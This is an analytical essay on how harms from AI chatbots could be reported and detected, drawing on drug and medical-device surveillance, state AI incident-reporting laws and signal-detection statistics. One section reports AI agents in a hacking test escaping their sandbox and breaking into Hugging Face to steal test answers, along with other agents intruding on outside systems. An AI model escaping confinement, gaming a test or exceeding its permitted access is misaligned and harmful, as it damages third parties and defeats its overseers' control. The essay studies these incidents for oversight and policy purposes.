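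The numbers show how many studies mentioned each reason, not how many reports it prevented. But nearly all of these reasons would apply at least as strongly to chatbots. Psychiatrists have years of training about drugs but no training about which chatbot harms to report or where to report them. It is also harder to be sure that a chatbot caused a delusion than that a drug caused a rash. García-Abeijon and colleagues note that training sessions increase reporting, but that the effect wears off, so the sessions need to be repeated.

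Confidentiality ranks low among the reasons for not reporting harms, but it might rank higher if the form required a transcript of a patient's conversation with a chatbot. A form that required only a few facts about the outcome would avoid that problem.

Novelty and publicity also affect reporting. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* describes three patterns. Reports on a drug often rise just after it goes on sale and then decline (the Weber effect). When a harm is newly identified, more people report it (the notoriety effect), and reports also rise for similar drugs (the spillover effect).

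All three could be severe for chatbots. A company may replace its model before the early burst of reports has died down, so the latest version could look worse than an older one only because it is new. A well-publicised lawsuit about ChatGPT could increase reports about Claude even if Claude had not changed.

Making reporting easier brings in more reports, though perhaps not the ones a regulator most wants. The German study notes that reports in the European drug database increased after a change in the law took effect in 2012. Most of the increase seems to have come from members of the public reporting side effects that weren't serious.

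### Late and misfiled device reports

Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, checked whether manufacturers met their usual 30-day deadline. For 4.43 million reports received from September 2019 to December 2022, they compared the date the manufacturer said it learned of the event with the date the FDA got the report.

Manufacturers sent 71% of the reports on time. Another 4.5% took between one and six months, and 9.1% took longer. The remaining reports, almost one in six, had missing or invalid dates. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* says that over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline, but that total includes the reports without usable dates, some of which may have been on time. About 600,000 were definitely late, including 1,004 reports of deaths.

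Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. This is worrying for AI, where a few companies serve most users and one company that is slow to process complaints could leave a large gap in the national figures. Late reports were also more common for high-risk devices (22.4%) than for low-risk ones (6.9%).

Some harms are reported, but under the wrong category. In *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports*, Lalani and colleagues (2021) used a program to search the FDA's MAUDE database for phrases such as "patient died" in reports that the sender had not classified as deaths, then read a sample of the results. They estimated that 17% of the deaths in the database, or about 31,500, were in other categories, such as malfunction or injury.

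A report's category affects how the FDA handles it. The agency says it reviews all device reports, but according to Lalani and colleagues it routinely reviews every report only in the death category. The researchers could find the missing deaths only because the reports in MAUDE contained a written description as well as a code.

### Reports that doctors couldn't see

Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, was helping to remove an appendix when the stapler meant to cut and seal the tissue locked up. He later searched the FDA's public database for similar failures and found nothing. More than two-thirds of the leading surgeons he surveyed had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* shows that the public database received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions in 2016, while nearly 10,000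 malfunction reports went into a separate file that only the FDA could read.

The separate file, called alternative summary reporting, began in 2000 because about 15 people at the FDA had to review thousands of reports a month, many of them nearly identical. The agency let some manufacturers send a spreadsheet every three, six or 12 months instead, which made an unusual rise easier to spot. The programme grew to cover about 100 devices, but few people outside the agency knew about it. Robert Califf, who ran the FDA in 2016, said he had never heard of it.

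The FDA released the file in June 2019. KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* counted 5.7 million incidents, including 2.4 million involving blood glucose meters and 2.1 million involving dental implants. There were also 176 deaths, although the programme was supposed to exclude all deaths except some involving heart valves.

The manufacturers had reported these harms to the regulator, but a surgeon choosing a stapler, or a researcher comparing two brands, would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the public record. They could also have been misled when the exemption ended. Medtronic reported about 1,000 malfunctions and injuries from its surgical staples in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018. Anyone who didn't know the rules had changed might have thought the staples had become much more dangerous.

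Manufacturers can still submit summaries of malfunctions for more than 5,600 types of device, although these now appear in MAUDE. One entry can stand for many events, with the number in a note, so counting entries gives too low a total. An AI regulator that receives thousands of similar reports will be tempted to accept summaries too. That would be reasonable if each summary gave the number of events in its own public field.

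### What MAUDE shows about AI devices

By August 2024, the FDA had authorised 950 medical devices that use AI, the largest group of AI products already subject to compulsory harm reporting. Most are programs that help to read scans, and they have little in common with a chatbot.

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 823 of these devices to only 943 reports between 2010 and 2023. A laboratory machine that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose meter accounted for 594 of the reports. Babic and colleagues say that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of the reports, but this doesn't match their own breakdown, where the top four product types account for 82%. Both figures show that the reports are highly concentrated.

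About 91% of the reports described malfunctions. Only two recorded deaths, and the text of both indicates that the device was not to blame. In another report, classified as an injury, a heart test had wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer found that a human analyst, not the software, had made the mistake.

Basic information was missing more often than in reports on other devices.

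| Field | Missing for AI devices | Missing for devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

Follow-up often failed to fill these gaps. The glucose meter's manufacturer recorded that one user had refused to troubleshoot with its staff and that another never answered.

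Some faults can't appear in a report about one patient. Suppose a program gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, and only 30 of them have it. The program is badly wrong, but no single doctor could tell, because an 80% chance allows for some healthy patients. Doctors may also stop using a program that doesn't help them, and Babic and colleagues point out that nobody would think to report that.

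*From model failure to system harm* cites an earlier analysis of 266 reports on machine-learning devices, in which 16% described actual harm and 4% described near misses. Manufacturers filed 241 of the reports, and only 14 came from people with no duty to report. Mistakes in using the devices made up 7% of the events but were about four times as likely as device faults to have caused harm.

### Few harms or few reports?

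*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of AI devices had any reported adverse events and 5.8% had been recalled, both lower than the rates for comparable devices without AI. Perhaps the rates are lower because software that reads a scan, with a radiologist checking the result, hurts fewer people than other medical devices do.

Recalls suggest a way to test whether few reports mean few problems. If so, a device with a problem bad enough for a recall should have some reports. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 AI devices, of which 43 had been recalled. Only 14 of the 43 had a matching report in MAUDE. Another seven appeared in safety notices from European regulators, which left 22 recalled devices that appeared in neither source.

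Those 22 devices didn't necessarily hurt anyone. A manufacturer can find a fault itself and fix it in time, and Ren and colleagues matched the records by name, so they probably missed some reports. But a regulator who relied on MAUDE alone would have had no warning about most of the recalled devices, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that a product is safe.

A better test needs a second count that doesn't depend on anyone deciding to report. An editorial that BMJ Group quotes alongside the study of late reports calls for active surveillance using data from routine health care. For chatbots, a few hospitals could ask everyone admitted with psychosis about their chatbot use. If they found 40 cases in which doctors suspected a chatbot had contributed, and the national database held only two, the regulator would have a rough idea of how much it was missing. If the database held 35, a low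 national total would be much more reassuring.

### What the AI laws require

Manufacturers sent most of the 266 reports on machine-learning devices because the law required them to. A legal duty can therefore greatly increase reporting, but only for the events it covers.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced AI models to report "critical safety incidents". The three laws (SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, respectively) define the term identically (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) compares the state laws' deadlines with the European Union's rules. The EU also has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act.

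| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | What the report contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Little more than the date and a short description |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | The same definition | 72 hours, from the start of 2027 | Much the same |
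| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | The same definition | 72 hours, from the start of 2027 | Much the same |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | A serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to health | "Without undue delay" | Relevant information and possible remedies |
| EU code of practice | Developers that have signed it | The same kinds of incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the likely cause |

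The definition in the state laws has four parts. Three require that someone was hurt or something was damaged, and the highest threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased.

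There is no equivalent federal law. Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that no federal law clearly requires companies to report when a model breaks out of a test, although Curi and colleagues' headline about Anthropic's breaches referred to a White House reporting mandate. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a White House accord that commits them to four layers of controls and audits. Duball describes the federal framework as self-regulatory in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

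### How the Hugging Face breach missed the threshold

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for the public, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems without a human directing it. Five days later OpenAI said its own agents were responsible. It had been testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, could carry out cyberattacks. For the test, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work and confined the models to a sandbox, a closed environment with no internet access.

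The agents found a previously unknown software flaw and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face to steal the test answers. Nobody appears to have told them to do this.

It is hard to think of an event that a regulator would more want to hear about. But GovAI notes that, according to California officials, it did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. Nobody had died or been injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, which left only the part of the definition about deception. Arnold and Llerena work through its conditions:

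- **Deception.** The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers. But they may simply have used every means available, and the public account didn't show whether they had tried to hide it.
- **The purpose of the test.** The break-in happened during a test of hacking skills, but the test wasn't designed to provoke an attack on a real company. This condition was arguably met.
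- **Catastrophic risk.** The attack showed that the models were very capable, but so do most improvements in AI. It would be hard to prove that this event made mass deaths or enormous damage materially more likely.

An event has to meet all of these conditions, and a company would often need a full investigation to know whether it did. Arnold and Llerena object that the report should come first, because its purpose is to start the investigation. The drug rules avoid the problem by leaving the question of cause until after the report.

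In Europe, OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, which judged the information insufficient and opened an investigation. But Fischer and Presta doubt that OpenAI had to report at all. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to health, property or the environment, and the breach arguably caused none of these. The European Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding.

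Few people have defended California's threshold since. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, called the law's failure to cover the hack a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Even OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

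### What a duty to report would have changed

California could act against OpenAI without a report because Hugging Face had noticed the hack and announced it. The state's attorney general opened an investigation in September and served the company with a subpoena by early October. In November he sued, alleging that OpenAI's lack of safeguards had led to the hack (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, 2026).

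Fischer and Presta describe how one of OpenAI's agents got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI waited a month to tell the government, then wrote to an inbox for general enquiries. It later apologised. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. A legal duty to report quickly would have made the most difference in cases like these, where the company knows about an incident that the public doesn't. But Fischer and Presta think no breakout so far has clearly met the reporting threshold in the state laws.

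Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on how much the government could learn from an event. A company would have to report events that were unexpected, that revealed dangerous capabilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or that exposed a failure of its safeguards, even if nobody was hurt. Most of these reports could be short and periodic to limit the burden, with urgent reports only for the most severe events. The regulator would also have powers to request more detail, because a short report wouldn't be enough to establish how hard the sandbox was to escape or how long OpenAI took to notice.

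If a reporting rule uses a vague word like "unexpected", a company could decide that it had expected something all along. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have the power to refine the rules over time, which would help. A company might also avoid looking for problems that it would then have to report. Arnold and Llerena suggest setting minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company can't avoid its duty to report by doing a careless assessment.

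The state laws also leave out many organisations that are likely to see harm first. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, criticise the RAISE Act for relying on the computing power and money used to train a model to decide which models it covers. A cheaply trained model can be dangerous if somebody gives it access to a bank account or a hospital's records. The developer of a model that people download can't see what they do with it. Matias and Zhang would spread the duty to report along the whole supply chain, including businesses that build products on a model. They also warn that the RAISE Act gives some of those involved a reason to avoid reporting, and that no standards exist yet for what an AI incident report should include.

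### The over-agreeable chatbot under these laws

The state laws would almost certainly not cover the hypothetical chatbot that feeds 300 delusions a month, because the model hasn't deceived its developer and a delusion isn't a bodily injury. Neither the company that made the app nor a psychiatrist who saw three such patients would have a duty to report under these laws.

The EU rules fit the case better, because serious harm to a person's health can count without any hacking or loss of control. The code of practice explicitly includes mental health and gives signatories 15 days to report such harm. But the deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. If the patient's family complains only to the app's maker, the model's developer may never hear about it.

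Another California law, SB 243, comes closer to addressing chatbots' effects on ordinary users. Signed in October 2025, it covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. From July 2027, operators of these chatbots must report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to a crisis service and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The reports must not contain personal information about users.

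SB 243 shows that a law can require a useful number without collecting conversations or relying on a relative or doctor to file a form. But the number of referrals measures how often a safeguard operated, and is little evidence of how many people came to harm. If referrals fell from 10,000 to 5,000, fewer users might have been in danger, the operator might have lost half its users, or its detector might have stopped working. The state couldn't rule out a loss of users, because SB 243 doesn't require the operator to report how many people used the chatbot. The count would also leave out the user with a new theory of physics, unless that user also talked about suicide.

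## How signals are found in reports and counts

A regulator that doesn't know how many people use each chatbot can still compare the reports it receives. If delusions make up 5% of the reports on one model and 1% of the reports on the others, the difference comes from either the model or the people reporting on it. Drug regulators use this method, called disproportionality analysis, to screen databases that are too big for anyone to read. FAERS, the US database, received more than two million reports in 2025, nearly three times as many as in 2011 (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026, *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*).

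A company that knows how much people use its model can calculate a rate instead, which is usually better evidence.

### Comparing shares of reports

Suppose a regulator has 4,000 reports about chatbots, and 400 of them concern one model, Model X.

| | Reinforced delusions | Other harms | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 20 (a) | 380 (b) | 400 |
| Other models | 40 (c) | 3,560 (d) | 3,600 |

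The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the share of delusions in the first row divided by the share in the second:

PRR = (a / (a + b)) / (c / (c + d)) = (20 / 400) / (40 / 3,600) = 4.5

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares. The odds are 20 to 380 for Model X and 40 to 3,560 for the others:

ROR = (a × d) / (b × c) = 71,200 / 15,200 = 4.7

The two results are close because delusions are rare in both rows. If a harm made up half of the reports on one model and a quarter of the reports on the others, the PRR would be 2 and the ROR would be 3.

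Some of the difference could be chance. The 95% confidence interval for the ROR is:

exp(ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d))

Here the interval is about 2.7 to 8.1. Most of its width comes from the 20 in the first cell, so doubling the number of reports on other models would barely narrow it.

Another check is the chi-squared test, which measures how far the counts in the table are from those expected if the model made no difference. Model X accounts for 10% of all reports, so it should have about 10% of the 60 reports of delusions, or six, but it has 20. Chi-squared is about 37, or 34 with Yates's correction, a standard adjustment for small counts. Chance alone would produce a value above 4 only about 5% of the time.

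*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) gives the thresholds that analysts use most. For the PRR, they look for a ratio of at least 2, a chi-squared of at least 4 and at least three reports. For the ROR, they look for an interval entirely above 1 and at least three reports, though some require five. Model X passes both tests easily. The thresholds are conventions, and analysts change the minimum number of reports to suit the database and the harm.

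### Shrinking small counts

These ratios can be very high when there are few reports. Suppose that five of the 4,000 reports concern a small model, Model Y, and one of the five describes a delusion. Its PRR is 13.5, three times Model X's, because of one person's report.

Bayesian measures deal with this by pulling ratios based on little evidence towards 1. One of them, the information component (IC), compares the number of reports with the number expected. In the version that *Signals of interstitial lung disease with novel antineoplastic agents in ovarian cancer* uses, half a report is added to each:

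IC = log₂((observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5))

An IC of 0 means the harm turns up as often as expected, 1 means twice as often, and 2 means four times as often. Adding one half to both the observed and expected counts barely changes the ratio for Model X, which has 20 reports against an expected six. For Model Y, which has one report against an expected 0.075, it reduces the ratio from 13 to 2.6.

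| Measure | Model X (20 reports) | Model Y (1 report) | Usual threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRR | 4.5 | 13.5 | At least 2 |
| ROR, with the lower end of its interval | 4.7 (2.7) | 16.7 (1.8) | Lower end above 1 |
| IC, with the lower end of its interval | 1.7 (0.9) | 1.4 (−2.4) | Lower end above 0 |

Without the rule about three reports, Model Y would pass the ROR test. The IC rejects it without needing that rule.

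Another Bayesian method, the multi-item gamma-Poisson shrinker (MGPS), estimates how widely the ratios of observed to expected reports vary across all the products and harms in the database, and uses that estimate to set how much to shrink each ratio. The adjusted ratio is called the empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM). Analysts usually follow up a combination of product and harm if the lower end of the EBGM's 90% interval is at least 2.

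Shrinking slows detection somewhat. If Model Y really is dangerous, the regulator will have to wait for more reports before the IC shows a signal, and Model Y may have been replaced by then. The study of ovarian cancer drugs takes the opposite approach and follows up any combination that passes at least one of its three tests, which catches more real harms but also produces more false alarms.

### Why a high ratio doesn't mean a high risk

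A PRR of 4.5 means that delusions make up 4.5 times as large a share of Model X's reports as of other models' reports. It does not mean that Model X is 4.5 times as likely to feed a delusion, because several things can change that share without changing the risk.

Publicity is the most obvious cause of false signals. Suppose a newspaper story about Model X had tripled the reports of delusions for that model and no other. Without the story, there would have been about seven such reports out of 387, and the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) would have been about 1.6, below the usual threshold. Reviewers couldn't distinguish the effect of publicity from a dangerous model using the statistics alone, because the table would look the same in both cases.

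Reports of other harms also affect the PRR. If Model X had a fault that deleted people's files, and 600 of them reported it, the 20 reports of delusions would fall from 5% of the model's reports to 2%. The PRR would drop to 1.8 even though just as many people were becoming deluded.

The comparison also cannot detect a harm that all chatbots cause equally. If every model fed delusions at the same rate, each would have a PRR of about 1, however high the rate was. A regulator could compare chatbots with other products instead, but a comparison with, say, a spreadsheet program would mostly show that the two fail in different ways. Comparisons across product types might become easier for the FDA in its own field, since it plans to use AEMS for surveillance across different types of product.

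For these reasons, Cutroneo and colleagues distinguish a high ratio from a signal, which also requires someone to judge the link plausible enough to investigate. They complain that many published studies skip this step and treat the ratios as proof of cause, or use them to rank drugs by safety. A public database of AI harms would probably be misused in the same way. Rival companies would have an interest in rankings based on PRRs, and a company could easily come last because its lawsuit got the most publicity.

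### What a denominator adds

With a count of conversations, the company or regulator no longer has to rely on other harms for comparison. Suppose a classifier normally raises 10 alerts about delusions per 100,000 conversations. After an update it raises 13. The usual test is:

z = (observed − expected) / √expected

In 100,000 conversations, 13 alerts against an expected 10 give a z of 3 / √10, or about 0.9. Chance would produce 13 or more alerts about one time in five, so this result is too weak to justify withdrawing a model. In a million conversations, the same rates give 130 alerts against an expected 100, and z is 30 / √100, or 3. Chance would produce 130 or more alerts about once in 400 times.

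Detecting a small change takes far more conversations than detecting a large one. To reach a z of 3, a 30% rise needs 100 expected alerts, but a doubling needs only nine. Large providers could therefore detect small changes in a common problem, while a small companion app might detect only very large ones.

This assumes that the company knows the normal rate exactly. If its only evidence were one earlier month, with 100 alerts in a million conversations, the 100 would be uncertain as well, and z would be 30 / √(100 + 130), or about 2.

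The z-score also assumes that alerts occur independently, but they often won't, because one deluded user may trigger many. If each affected user set off five alerts, the 100 expected alerts would come from only 20 people. Chance would then typically move the total by about 22 instead of 10, and the z for 130 alerts would fall from 3 to 1.3. Counting users rather than alerts avoids this mistake.

A clear rise in alerts may also have nothing to do with the model. If the company had updated its classifier in the same week, the new classifier could have produced all 30 extra alerts from similar conversations. More data would only make the misleading result look more certain. The company could check by running the old and new classifiers on the same conversations for a week or two. It could make this comparison afterwards only if someone still had the text of the conversations.

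### A count without a baseline

OpenAI reported making over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 in *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, posted on its website on 30 October. *Our commitment to community safety*, from April 2026, describes the company's approach to violence. Trained staff review what its automated systems flag, and the company tells the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to other people.

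The October post gave almost nothing to compare the 200-plus referrals with. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the post has no figure for an earlier quarter, no number of users or conversations, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests or charges. Bot Mutiny adds that it leaves out how many accounts OpenAI banned.

If ChatGPT still had the 800 million weekly users it had in 2025, 200 referrals would be one for every 4 million users. That could mean that very few people plan violence with ChatGPT's help, that OpenAI finds very few of those who do, or that it finds many and refers only the worst. Each would call for a different response from a regulator.

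Suppose the next quarter's figure is 300. The difference would be far too large to be due to chance (a z of about 4.5), but it would be as hard to interpret as the crisis referrals that SB 243 counts. OpenAI might have hired more reviewers or started referring less serious cases. According to Rijo, its criteria are flexible, and a user need not have named a target, a method and a time to meet them. That flexibility is sensible when lives may be at stake, but it makes quarterly counts hard to compare.

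A referral doesn't confirm that there was a plot either. OpenAI said that its referrals were helping to disrupt violence and linked to two news stories as evidence. In one, police arrested a farmer in Brazil after OpenAI passed information to the FBI. He spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only what the farmer typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

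OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), the first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. OpenAI hasn't committed to particular statistics. The most useful details to include would be the number of active users, the number of conversations that staff reviewed, and the date of any change to the classifier or the criteria. None of these would reveal anything about an individual.

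OpenAI's child safety figures have a different problem. *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports from OpenAI to the US clearing house for missing and exploited children in the first half of 2026. But OpenAI said in its figures for early 2025 that it may file several reports about the same user or piece of content, so dividing the total by the number of users would not give the share of users involved.

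### Testing every week

Each time a company checks its chatbot's weekly numbers, it risks a false alarm. If it investigates any result that chance would produce 5% of the time, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95⁵²). If it normally gets 100 alerts a week and investigates only when the count is at least three standard deviations above normal (z ≥ 3), that chance falls to about 11%, but it will be slower to notice a small, lasting rise.

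The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, solves much of this problem by adding up small excesses. Each week the analyst takes the running total S, adds the new count x, and subtracts a reference value k. If the result is below zero, the total goes back to zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Suppose the normal count is 100 a week and the company wants to catch a rise to 110. It sets k halfway between them, at 105, and investigates when the total passes 50. In normal weeks the total tends to fall back towards zero. After a rise to 110, no single week stands out, because chance alone moves the count by about 10. But the total grows by about five a week, so it reaches 50 in about 10 weeks.

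A rule triggered by any single week with at least 130 alerts would take about 29 weeks on average to detect the same rise. It would also raise a false alarm about once every eight years, compared with less than once every 10 years for the CUSUM.

The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, is designed to reach a decision and stop. The analyst chooses two rates in advance, such as the normal 10 alerts per 100,000 conversations and a worrying 13, and keeps a score of which one fits better:

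score = alerts × ln(13/10) − 3 × (conversations / 100,000)

Each alert adds about 0.26 to the score, and every 100,000 conversations subtract 3. If the company accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real rise, it stops when the score reaches 4.5 and concludes that the rate has risen, or when it reaches −2.3 and concludes that it hasn't. Reaching a conclusion takes about 900,000 conversations on average if the true rate is 13 per 100,000, and about 600,000 if it is 10. A single test with the same error rates would need about 1.6 million.

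The SPRT suits the first days of a new release, when the company has to decide whether to continue. A large provider would handle a million conversations in less than a day. The CUSUM is better for the months that follow, because a harm could begin in any week, perhaps after users discover a new way of talking to the model. The company can't tell from either test why a rate has changed. If people talk to chatbots about their troubles more in January than in June, the company has to include that difference in the expected count, or it will get the same false alarm every winter.

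### Testing many harms at once

The same problem arises when a regulator tests many harms. Suppose it tracks 40 kinds of harm for 25 models, which makes 1,000 combinations. Even if no model were worse than any other, about 2.5% of the ROR intervals would lie above 1 by chance, producing about 25 false leads. The minimum number of reports would remove some of them.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, each of the 1,000 tests would need a z of about 3.9. A company with plenty of data could meet this threshold fairly easily, since detecting a 30% rise would take about 1.7 million conversations instead of a million. Model X would also pass the threshold. But a regulator that had received only three or four reports of a new harm would often miss it.

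Drug regulators mostly tolerate false leads and have people sort through them. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* describes a pilot project that reviewed about 500 statistical results from the records of British family doctors. The reviewers dismissed more than 400 at the first check, and some of the rest turned out to be delayed diagnoses.

That first check involves finding out whether the harm is already known and reading the reports behind the number. Cutroneo and colleagues stress the importance of the written descriptions, which contain the patient's history and the order of events. The public can download the coded fields of FAERS but has to request the descriptions under freedom of information law, because they contain sensitive details. An outside researcher can therefore calculate a PRR in an afternoon but has to wait for the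 descriptions to judge whether it points to a real harm.

AI may make the reading faster. Lopez and colleagues had a team of AI agents gather evidence on whether a drug had caused the event in 1,562 drug-event pairs from 215 FAERS reports. A junior assessor then read the agents' reasoning and gave the scores. The final judgments agreed with the experts' in 79.4% of pairs, but a junior assessor had also helped produce the experts' answers, which may have raised the agreement.

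The scale that Lopez and colleagues used awards a point for objective evidence of the harm, but their system classes every psychiatric disorder as a subjective symptom. This would be awkward for chatbots, because a delusion could never get that point, even if it had put somebody in hospital.

### Sending the question to the data

Drug regulators can also get rates without collecting everyone's medical records. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system for actively monitoring medicines after approval. The FDA piloted the system, called Sentinel, and fully launched it in 2016.

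Most of Sentinel's data comes from health insurers, who keep records of what they pay for, including prescriptions and hospital stays. Each insurer converts its records into a common format and stores them on its own computers. Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works* says that each organisation controls who can see its data. When the FDA has a question, Sentinel's operations centre writes a program and sends it to all the insurers, who run it and send back summary results for the centre to combine. According to Sentinel Initiative's *What's Happening with Sentinel*, the system covers about 138.7 million people for whom new data are currently being added.

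Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025) gives an example of how rates and reports work together. The FDA found a published case of an infant whose blood sugar fell dangerously low while the child was taking nadolol, a beta-blocker, to treat a growth made of blood vessels. One case couldn't show whether this was a one-off, so the FDA used Sentinel to find out how many children took beta-blockers, why they took them, and how often they developed low blood sugar. Based on the results and other evidence, the FDA approved new warnings on beta-blocker labels about children and people who can't describe their symptoms.

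A doctor's description of one patient raised the question there, and Sentinel's records supplied the denominator. Sentinel has been less productive when nobody had a question in advance. In its routine searches for unexpected harms, two analyses had produced statistically significant results by the end of 2024, and the FDA investigated both and closed them. The *Recommendations* paper cites a review of more than 2,400 drug safety signals, only 2.9% of which came from epidemiological data of this kind. Routine searches like Sentinel's are fairly new, so they may improve.

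Sentinel can also clear a product, which reports can rarely do because so many harms go unreported. The Sentinel Operations Center counts 17 studies between 2022 and 2024 after which the FDA decided that it didn't need to act, compared with four label changes. For alosetron, a bowel drug with special safety restrictions, Sentinel found that a serious complication was about as common as the label said. That helped persuade the FDA to remove the restrictions.

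A regulator could use the same design for chatbots. It would write a program to count, for example, users with repeated high scores for delusion in each model version, and the AI companies would run it and return the totals. Businesses that keep their own conversations under zero data retention could run it too. Everyone would use the same definition, so companies would no longer be counting different things. But the program could cover only the period for which the companies had kept text or scores.

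There are two important differences from Sentinel. First, an insurer didn't make the drug and has little reason to hide its side effects, whereas an AI company would be testing its own product, so the regulator would need some way to check that the company had run the right program on all of its data. Second, insurers' records contain the outcome, such as a hospital admission, which AI companies' records rarely do. Matching the two sets of records would give much better evidence than either alone, but it would link people's chats to their medical history.

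### Performance on known drug harms

Researchers test these methods on known side effects and on drug-event pairs with no known link, checking whether the method scores the known side effects higher. The usual summary is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen known side effect scores higher than a randomly chosen pair with no known link. *Methods for drug safety signal detection* explains that an AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

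On FAERS reports the results are fairly poor.

| Test | Method | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,148 drug-event pairs based on a database of side effects | IC | 0.67 |
| The same 1,148 pairs | EBGM | 0.66 |
| 158 pairs from a standard benchmark | IC | 0.62 |
| The same 158 pairs | EBGM | 0.60 |
| Four serious conditions, on average | MGPS | 0.68 |

The first four results are from *Combining a Pharmacological Network Model with a Bayesian Signal Detection Algorithm*, which used reports from 2004 to 2009. Adding information about how drugs relate to one another raised the AUC for the larger set to 0.71. The last result is from *An MCEM Framework for Drug Safety Signal Detection and Combination*, whose method raised the AUC to 0.72. Given one real side effect and one false one, the standard measures rank the real one higher about two times in three.

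Even these figures may overstate how well the methods work. Once a side effect becomes well known, doctors report it more, so a test that includes those later reports partly measures whether a method can find side effects that are already well known. *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions* was created to avoid this problem by letting researchers repeat the test year by year, using only the records that existed at the time.

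But the results differed widely between harms. In the test of four conditions, the AUC was only 0.58 for heart attacks and 0.69 for sudden kidney failure. Heart attacks are common in people who take no drugs, which probably makes a drug's contribution hard to see. Cutroneo and colleagues consider reports the best source for rare, serious events that drugs often cause, such as torsade de pointes, a dangerous disturbance of the heart's rhythm. They also cite an appraisal of the FDA's work that found disproportionality analysis effective for catching risks in drugs that had been on sale for less than five years.

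The method has also been useful to the FDA. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) followed 603 potential signals that the FDA identified from FAERS and made public between 2008 and 2019. By the end of 2021 the agency had resolved 413 of them, and 78% of those had led to regulatory action, nearly always a label change. FDA staff had already judged these signals worth listing, so they weren't raw statistical results, and the percentage reflects the whole process more than the PRR.

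Independent support for these decisions was weaker. The researchers found relevant published studies for 57 resolved signals that had been reported in 2014 and 2015, and those studies supported the FDA's action in only 17. Sentinel's published assessments covered four signals and supported the action in none. The FDA may have had evidence that it didn't publish, or it may have changed some labels as a precaution. An unnecessary warning on a label does little harm. Needlessly withdrawing a chatbot that millions of people use would do far more, so a regulator would want better evidence first.

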